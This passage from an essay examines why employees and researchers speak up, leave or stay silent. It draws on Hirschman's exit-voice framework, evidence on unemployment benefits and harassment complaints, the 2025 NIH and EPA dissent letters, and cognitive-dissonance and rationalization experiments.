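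After each session, the students rated how they would respond if the session had been a month in a real job. Voice averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale among those with the better alternative and 3.81 among the rest. The published table marks this difference as significant at the 1 percent level, but its F of 3.07 corresponds to a p of about 0.08. The error is probably in the significance mark rather than the F, because a slightly larger difference in the same column, 0.32 between the more and less satisfied students, has an F of only 4.25. The analysis also seems to have treated each student's three questionnaires as coming from three people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

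At the end, each student had to choose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Forty students had the better alternative and forty had the worse one.

| Memo | Better alternative | Worse alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: asks for a transfer to the other task | 16 | 8 |
| Voice: offers suggestions and asks to discuss them | 11 | 12 |
| Loyalty: prefers to stay with the current task | 6 | 7 |
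| Neglect: admits to losing enthusiasm but continues | 7 | 13 |

The quality of the alternative made almost no difference to how often students chose voice. Students with the worse alternative chose exit half as often as students with the better one, and neglect nearly twice as often. Rusbult and colleagues reported only one test of the effect of alternatives, which was whether students with the better one were more likely to choose an active memo (exit or voice). Twenty-seven of them did, compared with 20 of the others (z = 1.62). The researchers marked this as significant in their table, but it falls just short of 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A chi-square test of all four rows gives a p of about 0.2, so differences this large would be fairly common even if the alternatives had no effect.

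The results for voice may differ between the ratings and the memos because students could rate both exit and voice highly but send only one memo. Those willing to do either may have asked for the transfer when it paid well. The voice memo also began by saying that the writer wanted to keep working on the current task, which ruled out a threat of exit. By contrast, a researcher with an outside offer can mention it in her memo and still accept it if the director refuses to listen.

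If the difference in neglect is real, poor alternatives led people who would have left to stop trying instead, and a study that counted only complaints would have found no effect. Allen and Tüselmann (2009), in *All powerful voice?*, argue for this reason that studies of employee voice should routinely measure exit, loyalty and neglect too, since power underlies all of them. But the newsroom ratings don't support the claim that poor alternatives increase neglect, which averaged 2.43 with the better alternative and 2.42 with the worse one. The other two studies found no reliable link either.

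Rusbult and colleagues pooled the three studies and found good overall support for a link between better alternatives and voice (combined z = 3.74). They acknowledged that none of the studies had measured actual behavior, so the pooled result is mostly about what people say they do or would do. They also found a positive link between investment and voice (z = 2.26). This link was strongest among satisfied employees, though in the utility survey the extra effect of satisfaction could have been due to chance. Ruth likes everything about her job except the agenda, so on this evidence her investment should make her more willing to speak.

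Twelve years later, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed the research that had grown out of Hirschman's book and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought researchers needed to separate the aspects of exit, voice and loyalty before they could derive testable hypotheses. The Kentucky scenario illustrates the problem. Its voice questions had a reliability of only 0.45, where 1 means the answers are perfectly consistent, so a student who would talk to the supervisor would not necessarily do the other things on the list. Averaging answers about safe and risky acts can't show whether fear of dismissal keeps people quiet.

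### What happens when losing a job gets worse

A better test would change how bad dismissal would be for some employees but not others. Changes in unemployment benefits come close to this. In the United States, people who resign without good cause generally can't claim benefits, so a cut makes dismissal worse but barely changes the appeal of resigning. This separates the fear of dismissal from the threat of exit, which the utility survey could not do.

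*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026) used such a cut to study complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination laws. At least 1 in 28 American workers reports sexual harassment each year in anonymous surveys, but only about 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge. The agency notifies the employer within ten days, and complainants can rarely stay anonymous. Nearly two thirds of the charges from 2000 to 2015 involved retaliation, most often dismissal.

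Their model resembles the calculation above, with the severity of the harassment in place of the researcher's chance of success. A worker files a charge if the compensation and relief she can expect outweigh the risk of losing her job. When jobs are scarce or unemployment benefits are low, she has more to lose, so the harassment has to be worse before she reports it.

This gave Dahl and Knepper a way to study complaints that people never made. If workers with worse options keep quiet about milder cases, the cases they report should be more serious on average. The agency's records show which charges had merit, meaning that the agency found reasonable cause or the complainant obtained a settlement or other benefit. A rising share of charges with merit would suggest that more people were staying silent.

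In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. It also tightened its eligibility rules. Over the next two years or so, the share of the state's short-term unemployed who received benefits fell from 33 to 10 percent. The share of harassment charges that had merit rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states, an increase of more than 30 percent.

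Dahl and Knepper also compared industries and states as unemployment rose and fell between 2000 and 2016. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5 to 0.7 percent. This effect is much smaller than the one in North Carolina, and a recession changes more than what workers lose if they are dismissed. Companies might also have less money to defend themselves against charges. That would not explain the North Carolina result, because a cut in public benefits doesn't affect a company's legal budget.

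Internet search data support the same conclusion. National searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose and fell with unemployment and were about 150 percent above their January 2004 level at the height of the Great Recession. Formal charges barely changed. Dahl and Knepper treat the searches as a measure of how much harassment occurs, reported or not. That is plausible, but people search for a phrase for many reasons, and these figures cover only one country and one deep recession.

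A rise in the share of harassment charges with merit may not come only from missing complaints. In Dahl and Knepper's model, employers who expect workers to stay silent may let harassment get worse, which would also raise the share of serious charges. Both the missing complaints and the worse harassment begin with workers who are less willing to report.

More generous benefits seem to have the opposite effect. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints concerned real hazards. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. The calculation predicts this pattern because the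 value of leaving affects the choice between speech and silence only through r.

These studies are the best evidence here that fear of dismissal silences people with poor alternatives, because in them a policy change altered how much workers would lose if they were dismissed. The fear has some basis, since earlier research by Boone and colleagues, which Dahl and Knepper cite, found that workers who reported accidents were more likely to lose their jobs afterwards.

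### How far the findings apply to researchers

The students had course credit and at most a few dollars at stake. The utility employees averaged 12.5 years of schooling, about the same as a high school graduate. Harassment complaints come disproportionately from restaurants, hotels and shops. A benefit cut of $185 a week matters a great deal to a waitress but much less to a well-paid researcher with savings.

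Researchers may still have a lot to lose. A waitress who loses her job can often do the same work at another restaurant, at least when the economy is healthy, while Ruth can't do her work anywhere else. The software job would protect her from hardship, but she would lose the work she has spent years learning to do. Her q may be further below her s than the waitress's q is below hers, even though Ruth is much less likely to have trouble paying rent.

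In a small field, dismissal can also worsen a researcher's exit option. The calculation uses the same q for a dismissed researcher as for one who leaves quietly, but a future employer will probably call her old director. Suppose that leaving quietly is worth 40 to her and leaving after a dismissal only 15. Speaking is then worth 49 and silence 50, so she stays silent, even though her job offers would suggest that she could safely speak. Studies that measure only how easily employees could find another job will not detect this constraint on her.

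Most of the strongest evidence also concerns wrongs such as harassment and unsafe machinery, rather than disputes about method. An employer who tolerates such wrongs, like the unfinished safety test that Ruth might have reported, usually wants to keep them quiet. A director who has chosen a method that won't work may be grateful to find out early, so r may well be lower in a dispute about method. But no agency will investigate whether a method works on large networks, and the person who judges the objection is often the one who chose the method, so p could be lower too. Halving both r and p in the original example raises the lower limit from 20 to 40, so more researchers would stay silent even though speaking had become less dangerous.

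Evidence from professionals suggests that job alternatives may matter less to voice than to exit. *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Roberts, 2004) surveyed 156 people, including managers, lawyers, teachers and nurses. It measured four personality traits, such as extraversion and self-control, and six features of the work situation, including job alternatives, support from leaders and the fairness of procedures. Personality was the better predictor of neglect and of both considerate and aggressive voice, while the work situation better predicted exit and loyalty.

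This fits the utility survey, where alternatives, satisfaction and investment explained exit far better than voice. It suggests that two researchers with the same job offers and doubts may behave differently because one is more outgoing. But Roberts compared personality with all six features of the situation together, so her result doesn't show how much alternatives matter on their own. She also relied on self-reports, and her sample was small for ten predictors.

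Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, analyzed a 1979 survey of US federal employees and found that greater job satisfaction and investment were associated with more voice and loyalty and less exit and neglect. The link between investment and voice is therefore not limited to telephone workers. However, federal employees are harder to dismiss than most American workers, and the same investment may make a researcher on a one-year contract more cautious.

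Comparing tenured professors with researchers on short contracts in the same field could help separate the two explanations for silence. If researchers with poor alternatives keep quiet because they fear dismissal, having few alternatives should strongly discourage those on short contracts from speaking up, but have little effect on tenured professors. If they keep quiet because nobody listens to people who can't credibly threaten to leave, tenure should make much less difference.

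## Dissent by government scientists

Many US government scientists have training as specialized as Ruth's but are harder to dismiss. After a probationary period, they can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which acts as a court for the civil service. If researchers with poor alternatives keep quiet mainly because they fear losing their jobs, federal scientists should speak more freely than Ruth. In the summer of 2025, staff at two agencies learned how much this right protected them.

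### The two declarations

On June 9, 2025, more than 300 current and former workers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sent an open letter to their director, Jay Bhattacharya. They modeled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against pandemic lockdowns that he had helped write in 2020. The NIH letter, *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025) by 27 UNIHTED, a group of current and former NIH workers, makes five demands of Bhattacharya: restore grants that NIH delayed or ended for political reasons, let peer-reviewed work with foreign scientists continue, restore independent peer review, drop a 15 percent cap on overhead payments to universities, and reinstate dismissed staff.

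Three weeks later, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent a "declaration of dissent" to its administrator, Lee Zeldin. *US environment agency employees say Trump administration undermining mission* (Volcovici, 2025) lists their concerns: partisan messages in official communications, disregard for the agency's own scientific assessments, the abandonment of environmental justice, the dismantling of the research office and a culture of fear. The staff urged Zeldin to correct course but made fewer specific requests than the NIH staff.

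Ruth doubts an agenda that she helped to build, whereas the federal scientists objected to changes that political appointees had imposed on them. Much of their objection concerned law and public health, which no experiment could settle. But the NIH staff were also arguing about the research agenda itself, because their leaders had cut off work on health disparities, long COVID and the health effects of climate change.

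The same cuts probably made it harder for scientists to leave NIH as their disagreement grew. Those who leave may well look for work at universities, and by the signers' count NIH had ended 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion since January.

### Who signed by name

About 90 people on the original NIH staff list gave their names. The rest, well over 200, signed as "Anonymous", with their initials, or under invented names such as Jane Doe. The organizers wrote that many other colleagues agreed but stayed off the list for fear of retaliation. Nobody can check that claim, but the anonymous entries are direct evidence that most signers did not trust their legal protection enough to identify themselves.

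More than 15 of the people at NIH who signed by name are students and research fellows, who normally hold temporary posts and so lack job security. They may have signed because a fellow who will leave in a year or two has less to lose. They may also be a few unusually bold exceptions, since thousands of other fellows did not sign.

About a quarter of the named signers had already lost their jobs or were facing layoffs. NIH could do little more to them, so they had no need to hide their names to avoid dismissal. Yet dozens of others in the same position signed anonymously. They may have hoped to get their jobs back, or worried about what a future employer would think.

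At the EPA, 174 of the first 278 signers (63 percent) gave their full names, according to Volcovici. Less than a third did so at NIH. In the three weeks between the letters, the NIH staff who wrote the first one kept their jobs, which may have made signing look safer to EPA staff than it was. But different people organized the two letters, and the agencies' staff may have differed in other ways.

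### How management responded

Bhattacharya had invited dissent at his confirmation hearing, calling it "the very essence of science" (Ellgren, 2025). In his written reply to the declaration, he complained of "fundamental misconceptions" about NIH policy, including its support for international collaboration, but spoke favorably of respectful dissent (Michigan Public, 2025). Most signers suffered no penalty.

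The exception was Jenna Norton, a program officer who had helped organize the letter and kept criticizing the administration in public. On November 13, 2025, her first day back after a government shutdown, NIH put her on leave without explanation, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Program Officer Placed on Administrative Leave After Speaking Out* (2025). The leave was paid and officially "non-disciplinary". NIH ordered her back to work on May 4, 2026, again without giving a reason. Her whistleblower complaint was still pending in November 2026, her lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin wrote in *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026).

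Within days, on July 3, 2025, the EPA put about 140 signers of the dissent letter on leave and began an investigation. A spokesperson announced a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who were "unlawfully undermining" the administration's agenda, according to MPR News' *Former Duluth EPA biologists sue Trump administration, alleging they were fired illegally* (2026). In a letter that Senator Murray's office (2026) published a year later, 22 senators wrote that the agency had since fired 20 people and suspended the rest. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) had reported around 15 dismissals.

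According to the senators' figures, about one in seven people placed on leave lost their jobs, somewhat below the one-in-five risk in the earlier dismissal calculation. At NIH, one of about 90 named signers spent six months on paid leave. But a scientist deciding whether to sign in June 2025 had neither figure and had to guess how her leaders would react. Signing led to very different results at different agencies.

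PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) compares five dissent letters by federal workers. PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility) is an advocacy group that is helping fired EPA staff with their appeals, so it has a side in the dispute. NASA and the National Science Foundation punished no signers. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then let them return to work. By May 2026, only the EPA still stood by its punishments.

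Bhattacharya tolerated dissent at NIH and Zeldin punished it at the EPA, but the two cases differed in too many other ways to be treated as an experiment. Bhattacharya had praised dissent so publicly that punishing hundreds of signers would have embarrassed him. The EPA staff accused Zeldin of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission, and more of them gave their names than at NIH, which made them easier to punish.

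### What job protection was worth

Danielle Kaeding of Wisconsin Public Radio described the internal advice that EPA leaders received. On July 1, the head of the ethics office found that the signers had broken no ethics rules. The next day, an agency lawyer advised leaders not to act against them. On August 28, the lawyer warned that employees could argue that dismissal was illegal retaliation for protected speech. The EPA fired two of the signers, the biologists Alexander Cole and Stephanie Eytcheson, the following day.

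Both biologists worked at a laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, that studies how chemicals affect living things in the environment. Cole helped run a database used in risk assessments for thousands of chemicals and had received a performance award. Both were still on probation, so they could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Their lawyers argue that the EPA chose probationary staff for this reason, while most signers with stronger protection received a two-week suspension or a reprimand.

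The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the lawyers are right. Seven of the 20 people the EPA fired were on probation. If only 10 of the 140 people on leave were on probation, the agency fired 70 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest, so job protection made a large difference. If 49 were on probation, it fired 14 percent of each group, so job protection made no difference. The agency reportedly said it chose the people it fired because they had "public-facing" roles.

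Protection was also slow. Six of the fired employees appealed to the Board in late 2025, and their cases were still pending in May 2026. Dozens of suspended staff were challenging their punishments with help from two whistleblower groups, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026). The seven probationary employees sued in federal court that summer. Even a scientist who gets her post back after a year or two may find that her experiment has ended and her colleagues have left.

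Leaders can also try to weaken the protection. In September, Wagner (2026) reported in *EPA union sues management over contract termination* that the employees' union had accused the EPA of ending the union's contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline. If the union is right about the motive, the agency acted as Gehlbach's model predicts leaders will when they can make voice harder.

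### Whether reprisals reduced later dissent

The campaign continued after the EPA's reprisals, but they seem to have led signers to stay anonymous. Stand Up for Science's *Join With Us in Supporting the EPA Staff* hosts a copy of the declaration that the group posted after the agency had begun sending leave notices. It lists 620 signers, all as anonymous, which is more than twice the number on the first day. Some of the new signers may have joined before July 3, so the increase doesn't show that the reprisals provoked people into signing.

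Hiding the names protected the signers but weakened the letter. A scientist reading the later version could see how many people agreed with her, but not whether they included her branch chief or others whose judgment she trusted. Zeldin could more easily dismiss the signers as junior or uninformed, and he couldn't ask any of them for details. An anonymous signer also can't credibly threaten to leave.

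Some of the people whom the EPA punished kept arguing through appeals and lawsuits. Cole told MPR News that he did not regret signing. But these people had already been punished, so their continued use of voice reveals little about colleagues who saw the punishments and were deciding whether to sign the next letter.

At NIH, rumors of punishment may have discouraged some dissent. After Norton's suspension, 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 11/16/2025* (2025) reported leaks from a closed meeting at which NIH leaders had discussed action against other named signers. PEER's comparison suggests that no such action followed, but a signer who heard the rumor that November could not have known that none would, and had good reason to be more careful.

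On the first anniversary of the declaration, 72 current and former NIH workers published a longer account of the damage they saw (27 UNIHTED, 2026). More than 600 NIH staff eventually signed the original. The smaller number isn't good evidence of fear, since writing a long document takes far more work than signing a letter, and many of the original signers had left or lost their jobs. *A year after sounding the alarm* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the dissenters thought political influence had become entrenched at NIH. This could also explain a decline, since a second letter may have looked pointless even to people who thought it safe.

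A much larger study suggests that intimidation makes some scientists quieter and others more outspoken. For *The Advancement of Knowledge amidst Exit, Voice and Silence Responses*, Peetz, Hales and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 scientists around the world about intimidation from inside and outside their organizations. After the most serious incident, 23 percent spoke about their research less often and 20 percent more often. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the average would show almost no effect, even though intimidation changed the behavior of more than two in five.

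Whether a scientist gave up speaking out appeared to depend on how much the incident had damaged her self-confidence and on whether senior managers supported her or encouraged independent research. At the EPA, the punishment came from senior managers, so on this evidence one would expect more silence there than in the survey as a whole. But the link with management may partly reflect how scientists remember events, since those who gave up speaking out may judge their managers more harshly in hindsight.

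Many of those surveyed responded by leaving their research field, their job or the sector. Surveys tend to miss people who have left science, so the true share who stopped speaking may be higher than 23 percent. The survey also measured how often scientists talked about their own research, which is different from criticizing an employer's agenda. A toxicologist could give more public lectures after a company threatened her and still say nothing when her director canceled a colleague's project.

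Silence of either kind can affect more than the person who keeps quiet. In a related article, Peetz, Murray and colleagues point out that intimidation can cause advances to be ignored or hidden, or prevent scientists from making them at all. Because no one files complaints about experiments that were never run, this loss is even harder to count than the missing harassment charges in Dahl and Knepper's work.

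### Career staff under earlier presidents

Political appointees had clashed with career staff long before 2025. Marissa Golden used Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty, along with neglect, to study how federal agencies responded to the Reagan administration in the 1980s. *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Taggart and Bedwell, 2023) summarizes her argument. Other scholars had described career staff as either cooperating with elected leaders or resisting them. Golden thought this too simple, because the response depended on five features that varied by agency: ideology, the agency's dominant profession, its esprit, its history and the confidence of its career staff.

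Her list includes neither outside job offers nor formal job protection. Civil service rules were broadly similar across agencies, so they could hardly explain why staffs responded differently. The factors she lists concern what people in an agency believe and how confident they are, which fits the finding of Peetz and colleagues about self-confidence. Her list also suggests a limit to the bargaining models, in which two groups with the same exit options and the same consequences for speaking up should behave alike.

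The 2025 episodes look different from Golden's cases in one respect. Staff at five agencies protested in much the same way, with an open letter, but their leaders reacted very differently. However, an open letter is visible to outsiders. What staff did quietly, which Golden's categories would cover, could have varied just as much as in the 1980s.

In 2019 and 2020, Taggart and Bedwell interviewed 12 employees of four agencies that manage public land, such as the National Park Service, to look for quieter responses. Some interviewees described people who asked to move to another project but stayed loyal to the agency. Others described colleagues who deliberately obstructed policies they disliked, or did only the minimum. A few responded to a policy they opposed by working harder than their job required, which doesn't fit the description of either "neglect" or patient waiting.

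Senior employees described more ways of dissenting than junior ones did. This fits Hirschman's view that voice is an art people learn by practice, though senior staff may have had more time to collect stories. The researchers invited 107 people and interviewed only 12, many of whom said the subject resonated with them. The interviews therefore show that these responses exist, but not how common they are. Interviewees were more willing to describe rule-breaking by colleagues than their own.

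### When leaders want staff to leave

A dissatisfied federal scientist can leave government, but she can often also transfer within her agency or move to another one. When a biologist moves to another laboratory in the same agency, her old project loses a critic but the government keeps her expertise. If she joins a company, the government loses her expertise as well.

Whitford and Lee (2015), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty with Multiple Exit Options*, took account of such differences when they studied how loyalty and voice affect federal employees' intentions to leave. They extended earlier work on the public workforce that had treated leaving as a single outcome. Intentions are an imperfect guide to behavior, since many people who plan to leave never do. Whitford and Lee also tested whether employees who have a voice are less likely to want to leave, not whether employees with somewhere to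 go are more likely to speak up, so their study can't be used to choose between Hirschman's two claims about exit options.

Langbein and Stazyk, in *The Anatomy of Retention in the U.S. Federal Government*, found that employee voice was especially useful for keeping federal staff. Public agencies usually can't offer the financial rewards that companies use to retain people, but their employees often care more about the work itself. A manager who needs to keep experienced scientists therefore has a practical reason to hear them out, even when he disagrees.

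Threatening to resign gave EPA staff no leverage in 2025, because the agency's leaders wanted a smaller staff and were offering to pay people to leave. The signers wrote that the administration had offered several rounds of resignation and retirement deals since January. They also quoted the White House budget director, Russell Vought, as saying he wanted the agency's employees "to not want to go to work". In Gehlbach's model, this is the case in which leaders would do well without the members (a high q_L).

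The EPA's toxicologists were hard to replace quickly, but that gave them little power over leaders who were already dissolving the research office that employed many of the agency's scientists. Ruth's skills would likewise give her much less influence if the board hired a new director to close her project.

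## How staying can turn into defending the agenda

The government scientists who signed as "Jane Doe" hid their names, but they knew that they disagreed. A researcher who keeps working on an agenda she distrusts may stop disagreeing, even though no new result has resolved her objections. This can happen without anyone threatening her, and she may feel that she has become more patient about research.

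### How a doubt can disappear

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when one of their beliefs conflicts with another belief or with something they have done. According to his theory, people try to get rid of the discomfort, and if they can't undo what they did, they tend to change what they believe.

For Ruth, the process would start with her years of specialized training. They are a severe initiation, and she can't get them back. Her poor exit option matters next. If a rival institute with a better method offered her a post, she could admit that the old method had failed and still use much of what she knows. But her only alternative is the software job, so admitting it means either giving up research or spending her days on work she thinks is hopeless. Then another large test fails, and she has to make sense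 of it.

She could leave or try to change the director's mind, but she could also come to think that he was right about the engineering. She would give up nothing by agreeing with him, and she could enjoy her job again. She wouldn't change her mind deliberately. After a failed run, she might notice that a shortage of memory had forced her to simplify the test, and find this explanation more convincing than she would have a year earlier. Such problems do happen, so she would never have to believe anything absurd. But after six failures, each with its own excuse, she would no longer see the common cause that had worried her.

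Hirschman drew on dissonance theory to describe what he called "unconscious loyalist behavior". A member who doesn't notice the organization's decline stays, as a loyal member would, but she feels no discontent and so has no complaint to raise. Job protection might persuade a silent skeptic to write a memo setting out her objections, but it wouldn't affect a researcher who no longer has any.

### Hirschman's prediction of a late fight

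Hirschman also expected that, although a severe initiation delays voice, members who went through one would fight harder once they admitted the organization's decline than members who had joined easily. They can no longer deny the problem, so the remaining way to justify what they went through to join is to fix the organization.

Suppose a programmer joined the institute when Ruth did and learned what he needed in six weeks. He might complain about the failed tests in his first year and leave in his second. Ruth might say nothing for six years, then write three memos in a month. Her director would get little of the gradual warning that Hirschman's curve for loyal members implies, and he might take her sudden anger for a personal crisis.

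In research, however, it isn't obvious what such a member would fight for. Ruth could justify her years at the institute by persuading it to adopt a better method, which would save the organization. She could also justify them by trying to save the existing method, demanding more staff and computing power for one last attempt. Both are energetic uses of voice, but the second would prolong the bad bet.

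Hirschman planned to test the prediction with two psychologists, Mark Snyder and Philip Zimbardo. Earlier experiments had measured how much people liked a group soon after they joined. In the new one, the researchers would also look at what members did once the group had disappointed them. Hirschman's 1970 book contains only the design, in Appendix E, according to Psych Safety's summary. The three do not seem to have published any results, so the predicted late fight remains a conjecture.

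### The initiation experiments

More evidence supports the delay. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex. To join, a third had to read obscene words and explicit passages from novels aloud to a male experimenter. Another third read a few mild words, and the rest read nothing. All the women then listened to a recording that they thought was a live meeting of the group. It was about the sexual behavior of animals, and the researchers had made it as dull as they could.

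The women rated the discussion on nine scales, for a maximum total of 135. Those who had taken the embarrassing test gave it 97.6 on average, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after no test. The embarrassing test raised the rating of a boring conversation by about a fifth, while the mild test made almost no difference.

Explanations other than dissonance are possible. The obscene passages may have excited the women or led them to expect livelier meetings later, or anything might have seemed pleasant after such an ordeal. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) tried to rule these explanations out by using electric shocks, which are unrelated to the topic of a discussion. Women received mild or severe shocks, either as a test for joining a group or as part of a separate experiment. Severe shocks made the group more attractive only to women who had taken them to join. If relief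 had been the cause, women who received severe shocks in the separate experiment should have liked the discussion more too.

An embarrassing test teaches a student nothing about the group she is joining, so knowledge can't explain why she likes it more afterwards. But if Ruth thinks better of her method than an outsider does, part of the reason may be that her doctorate taught her a great deal about it. The experiments also lasted less than an afternoon, and none of the women had to decide whether a technical claim was true.

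### What the 2024 replication changed

Dissonance research as a whole has since lost some of its standing. In its best-known procedure, induced compliance, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion and make some of them feel free to refuse. According to the theory, those who felt free should move further toward the position they argued for, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

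*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. Participants with a free choice changed their attitudes no more than those with little choice. This result held when the researchers excluded some of the data, allowed for differences between laboratories or measured attitudes in another way. But people who had argued against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay.

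Writing the essay therefore seems to have changed the writers' minds, though perhaps not for the reason Festinger gave. They may have persuaded themselves while looking for arguments. Ruth has spent six years telling funders and students how promising the method is, which could have persuaded her in the same way, without any discomfort. If so, a researcher's duties may matter more than how easily she could leave. Staff who write the grant proposals would come to defend the agenda sooner than colleagues who have equally few alternatives but only maintain the software.

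Psychologists have not settled whether the failure counts against the theory or only against this way of testing it. The team discussed that question later the same year in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). Another project, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, set out to reanalyze data from 3,822 of the participants in 18 countries to test whether the effect depends on culture or on how people define themselves. The replication did not include a severe initiation, so it neither supports nor refutes the experiments with obscene words and shocks. The evidence from those experiments still comes from small groups of students tested more than half a century ago.

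### Experiments on restricted exit

Other experiments have varied how hard it is to leave instead of how hard it was to join. In *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, Laurin (2008) argued that people excuse an unfair system when they expect to remain subject to it. She drew partly on research about couples, including Rusbult's. Partners with poor alternatives tend to be more committed, and committed partners tend to judge each other's faults more kindly.

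In one of Laurin's studies, 35 Canadians from undergraduate courses read a forecast, supposedly from a group at Harvard, that leaving Canada would become harder or easier. They then rated their support for six programs for people in need, such as a soup kitchen and job training. She treated weak support as a sign that people were justifying society as it was. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 6.00 among those told that leaving would become easier and 5.35 among those told that it would become harder (p < 0.01), so both groups clearly favored the programs.

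A pilot test with 47 other participants showed no sign that the "harder" version made people identify more with Canada, though a sample that small could easily miss a small effect. The result still suggests that people can start to excuse a system without becoming more attached to it. If the same holds at work, a questionnaire about how attached staff feel to their institute won't show who has begun to defend its agenda.

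*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on the same idea. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one with 28 Canadian women. Half read that leaving Canada would become easier, and half that it would become harder. All then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including a 20 percent gap in starting salaries. Those who read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the country's system. The Association's *No Exit* reports that they were more inclined to attribute the gap to real differences between the sexes.

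When the researchers repeated the experiment with a text about Germany, the effect disappeared, which suggests that participants made excuses only for a system they had to live in. If the women had simply reasoned that a country people can't easily leave must be fair, without any wish to feel better about it, they should have reasoned the same way about Germany. The third experiment found a similar effect with the participants' own university, which resembles a research institute more than Canada does.

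Groups of about 14 women can't give a reliable estimate of how large the effect is. Every participant in that experiment also read that leaving would get either harder or easier, so the comparison can't show which text caused the difference. The first may have made people defend Canada, or the second may have made them more critical of it. If the second explanation is right, Ruth's lack of other jobs hasn't made her defend anything, but a good offer might make her notice more faults. That could also help explain why the telephone workers with better alternatives reported more voice, since they may have seen more to complain about.

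Applying these findings to research jobs is an inference. Ruth chose her institute, whereas few people choose their country. The participants read a paragraph about the future, while Ruth has lived with her poor alternatives for years. They gave opinions on social questions that no experiment could settle, but experiments can test whether Ruth's method predicts what a network will do. That may leave her less room for excuses. But she also has more at stake than anyone in these studies, and a failed prediction can always have another cause.

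### When people resist instead

People who can't leave often become angrier rather than more content. Psychologists call this reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more and push back when someone takes it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In one experiment with 76 students, some read that the government would definitely lower speed limits in cities. Others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. A third group read only that lower limits would improve safety. Compared with that third group, students who thought the change was certain favored the lower limits more (p = 0.04), and those who thought it was only likely favored them somewhat less (p = 0.06). Both effects came from students who drove often, as those who seldom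 drove had little reason to either accept the rule or fight it.

A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a cell phone while driving. People who thought the ban was definitely coming to the United States cared less about using their phones than people who read about the same ban in India. People who thought officials might still reject it cared more, even when the chance of rejection was small.

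The statistics for the second experiment need some caution, because Laurin and colleagues report comparisons between two groups with three degrees of freedom, where one would be usual. If their F values are right but the degrees of freedom are wrong, the contrasts between the United States and India remain significant, but the contrast between a definite American ban and no ban does not (p ≈ 0.06). The experiment would then still support the general pattern, but less firmly than it would if the published figures were correct.

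These studies tested restrictions on driving, not on leaving a job, but they suggest that even a faint hope of leaving could keep Ruth critical. The two other employers that use her method aren't hiring now, but they might later. If she hears every spring that one of them may open a post, she can't be sure she is stuck, and she may go on resenting the agenda. If both closed permanently, she might come to accept it. Staff could react to the director's decisions in the same way. Skeptics may become more opposed while the board is still debating whether to renew the project, and some of them may start to see the method's merits once the board has signed a five-year contract.

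Attention may also matter. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. A researcher rushing to finish a grant report might accept a ban on side projects that she would have fought when she was less busy.

Outside the laboratory, too, some people who could not leave have protested. When the Soviet Union refused exit visas to Jewish citizens, many formed dissident groups and attacked the whole regime. Laurin and her co-authors suggested that Soviet repression may have been too terrible to excuse. In 1974, Hirschman had argued almost the opposite, that Soviet leaders after Stalin still kept people from leaving but had set limits to repression, so more people dared to dissent. A third possibility is that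 a refusal never looked final because some applicants did get out. All three explanations could be true, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

Hirschman's article also describes a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, by the political scientists Orbell and Uno. Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status, in similar areas, to respond to neighborhood problems with voice. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for Black residents to move. They had much worse exit options than the students in Laurin's experiments, and had for years, yet they did not talk themselves into liking their neighborhoods. They could also see that other people lived better a few miles away. Ruth may have no such comparison, because nobody knows yet which method for predicting neural networks will work.

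### Telling defense from agreement

If nearly everyone at Ruth's institute supports the agenda, they may be defending it, they may have good reasons to agree, or the institute may have hired people who already believed in the method. The experiments suggest several observations that would distinguish between these explanations.

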